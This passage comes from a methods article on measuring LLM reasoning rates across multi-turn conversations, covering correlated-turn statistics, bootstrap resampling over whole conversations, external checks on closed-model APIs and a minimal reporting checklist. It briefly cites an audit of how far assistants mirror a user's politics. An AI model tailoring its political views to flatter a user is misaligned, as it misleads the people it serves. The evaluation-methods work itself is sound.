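| 200 | 20 | 4,000 | 4.9 points |
| 800 | 5 | 4,000 | 2.6 points |

Correlation between turns in the same conversation makes an overall rate less precise, but it makes comparisons between turns more precise because each conversation acts as its own control. With 200 conversations, the margin of error for the difference between turns one and five is about 6.8 percentage points if the correlation (ρ) is 0.5, and 9.6 if it is 0.

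In practice nobody knows ρ in advance, and conversations differ in length. The simplest solution is to draw 200 conversations at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, calculate the rate, and do this a few thousand times. The middle 95% of those rates gives the interval. *Computation, Not Memory* resamples whole sessions this way, and *evalci* (2026), a free Python library, can do the calculation.

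Many researchers don't correct for the dependence between turns in the same conversation. Schessl (2026), in *The Autocorrelation Blind Spot*, looked at about 30 papers with statistics on individual turns and found that 26 made no correction. In his own data of 202 conversations, 81 relationships seemed significant when he treated turns as independent, but 34 of them (42%) were no longer significant after correction. The 42% may not apply elsewhere. The data came from only five users, and his breakdown by type of measure gives 14% for one group and 33% for the other, which is hard to reconcile with 42% overall. But ignoring the dependence clearly makes results look more certain than they are. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) grouped the three answers from each conversation, and most of its standard errors for how far assistants mirror a user's politics grew.

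Conversations can also resemble each other. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same formula to prompts written from a common template. In the chatbot study, each opening message began ten conversations per chatbot, and the later lines came from one script. The 150 conversations per chatbot are therefore not 150 independent samples of what users might say, and a margin of error based on them would not account for how results might change with a different script.

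### Closed models

An evaluator who runs an open model on their own server can make all of these checks, but the provider of a closed model controls much of the evidence.

| What to check | Open model on own server | Closed model |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | The exact files | The name the provider returns |
| Text the model reads | All of it | The request, and the number of input tokens billed |
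| Whether the model reasoned | The reasoning itself | A block, a summary or a token count |
| Effect of different histories | Any history | Only histories the provider accepts |
| Why a block is missing | Visible in the output and server logs | Often unknown |

The evaluator can test indirectly whether the model read its old reasoning by sending the same conversation with and without it and comparing the input tokens billed. If the number doesn't rise when the request includes the reasoning, the model probably didn't read it. The evaluator can also keep the reasoning setting constant during tool calls and look for any list of dropped blocks in the response. This rules out some of the ways a server can turn reasoning off, but not all.

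The token count is harder to verify. *CoIn* (2025) describes an auditing system that detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time, but it needs a trusted third-party auditor. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) tries to estimate the hidden reasoning's length from outside. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) suggests checking whether the reported count is within a reasonable range for the question and answer.

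All three are about overcharging, which matters less for a reasoning rate because the rate depends only on whether the reported token count is above zero. Reporting 500 tokens instead of 300 doesn't change it. The rate would be wrong if the provider counted a few tokens for replies with no reasoning. A good test is to send some trivial messages with reasoning switched off, if the model allows it, and confirm that the count is zero.

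Outside tests can't show whether hidden reasoning is good or what the final prompt looked like. They also can't always show whether a model didn't reason on its own or the server prevented it from reasoning. A closed model's reasoning rate is best read as a measurement of the whole service on a particular date.

### How much checking is enough

Testing 200 five-turn conversations takes the same number of replies as a grid of 1,000 prompts, but it requires more input. If the history keeps only visible messages, the five requests in each conversation contain 25 messages in total, compared with five for five separate prompts. The turns in each conversation also have to run one after another. Most evaluators can afford the extra input, and prompt caching reduces its cost.

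The crossed design takes more work. The example above has seven distinct cells, because its three turn-one cells are identical. With 100 requests per cell and three samples of each request, that makes 2,100 replies, plus the work of preparing the histories. It is worth doing only to find out why the rate changes, for instance when deciding whether to fix the client or choose another model. The two-run screen is for developers deciding whether to delete reasoning, and other evaluators can skip it.

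The smallest useful set has four parts:

- Record the model version, provider, date and reasoning setting.
- Read the model's input on turns two and five. For a closed model, confirm that the client returns the old reasoning and check the billed input tokens.
- State the counting rule, give the numbers of truncated and failed replies, and check 50 replies by hand.
- Report the rate for each turn, with a margin of error from resampling whole conversations.

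Evaluators are most likely to skip the second part, which may also be the most valuable. It takes very little time, and collecting more data won't reveal that the software deleted the history.

A published rate isn't worth using if the paper omits the model version or reasoning setting. If the evaluator sent only separate prompts, the rate is still usable for first turns. If the test used conversations but the paper doesn't describe the form of the conversation history, the rate may be accurate only for the evaluator's software.

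A complete report can fit in a few sentences, as in this invented example: "On 1 December 2026, we ran 200 five-turn conversations with Model X version 2.1 through its developer's service, using default settings and returning all earlier reasoning. Each conversation contained the model's own earlier replies. The model wrote a non-empty reasoning block in 60% of its 1,000 replies (95% interval 55% to 65%, resampling conversations), and the rate fell from 78% on turn one to 47% on turn five. The 60% includes 12 replies that ran out of tokens while reasoning, and no requests failed."
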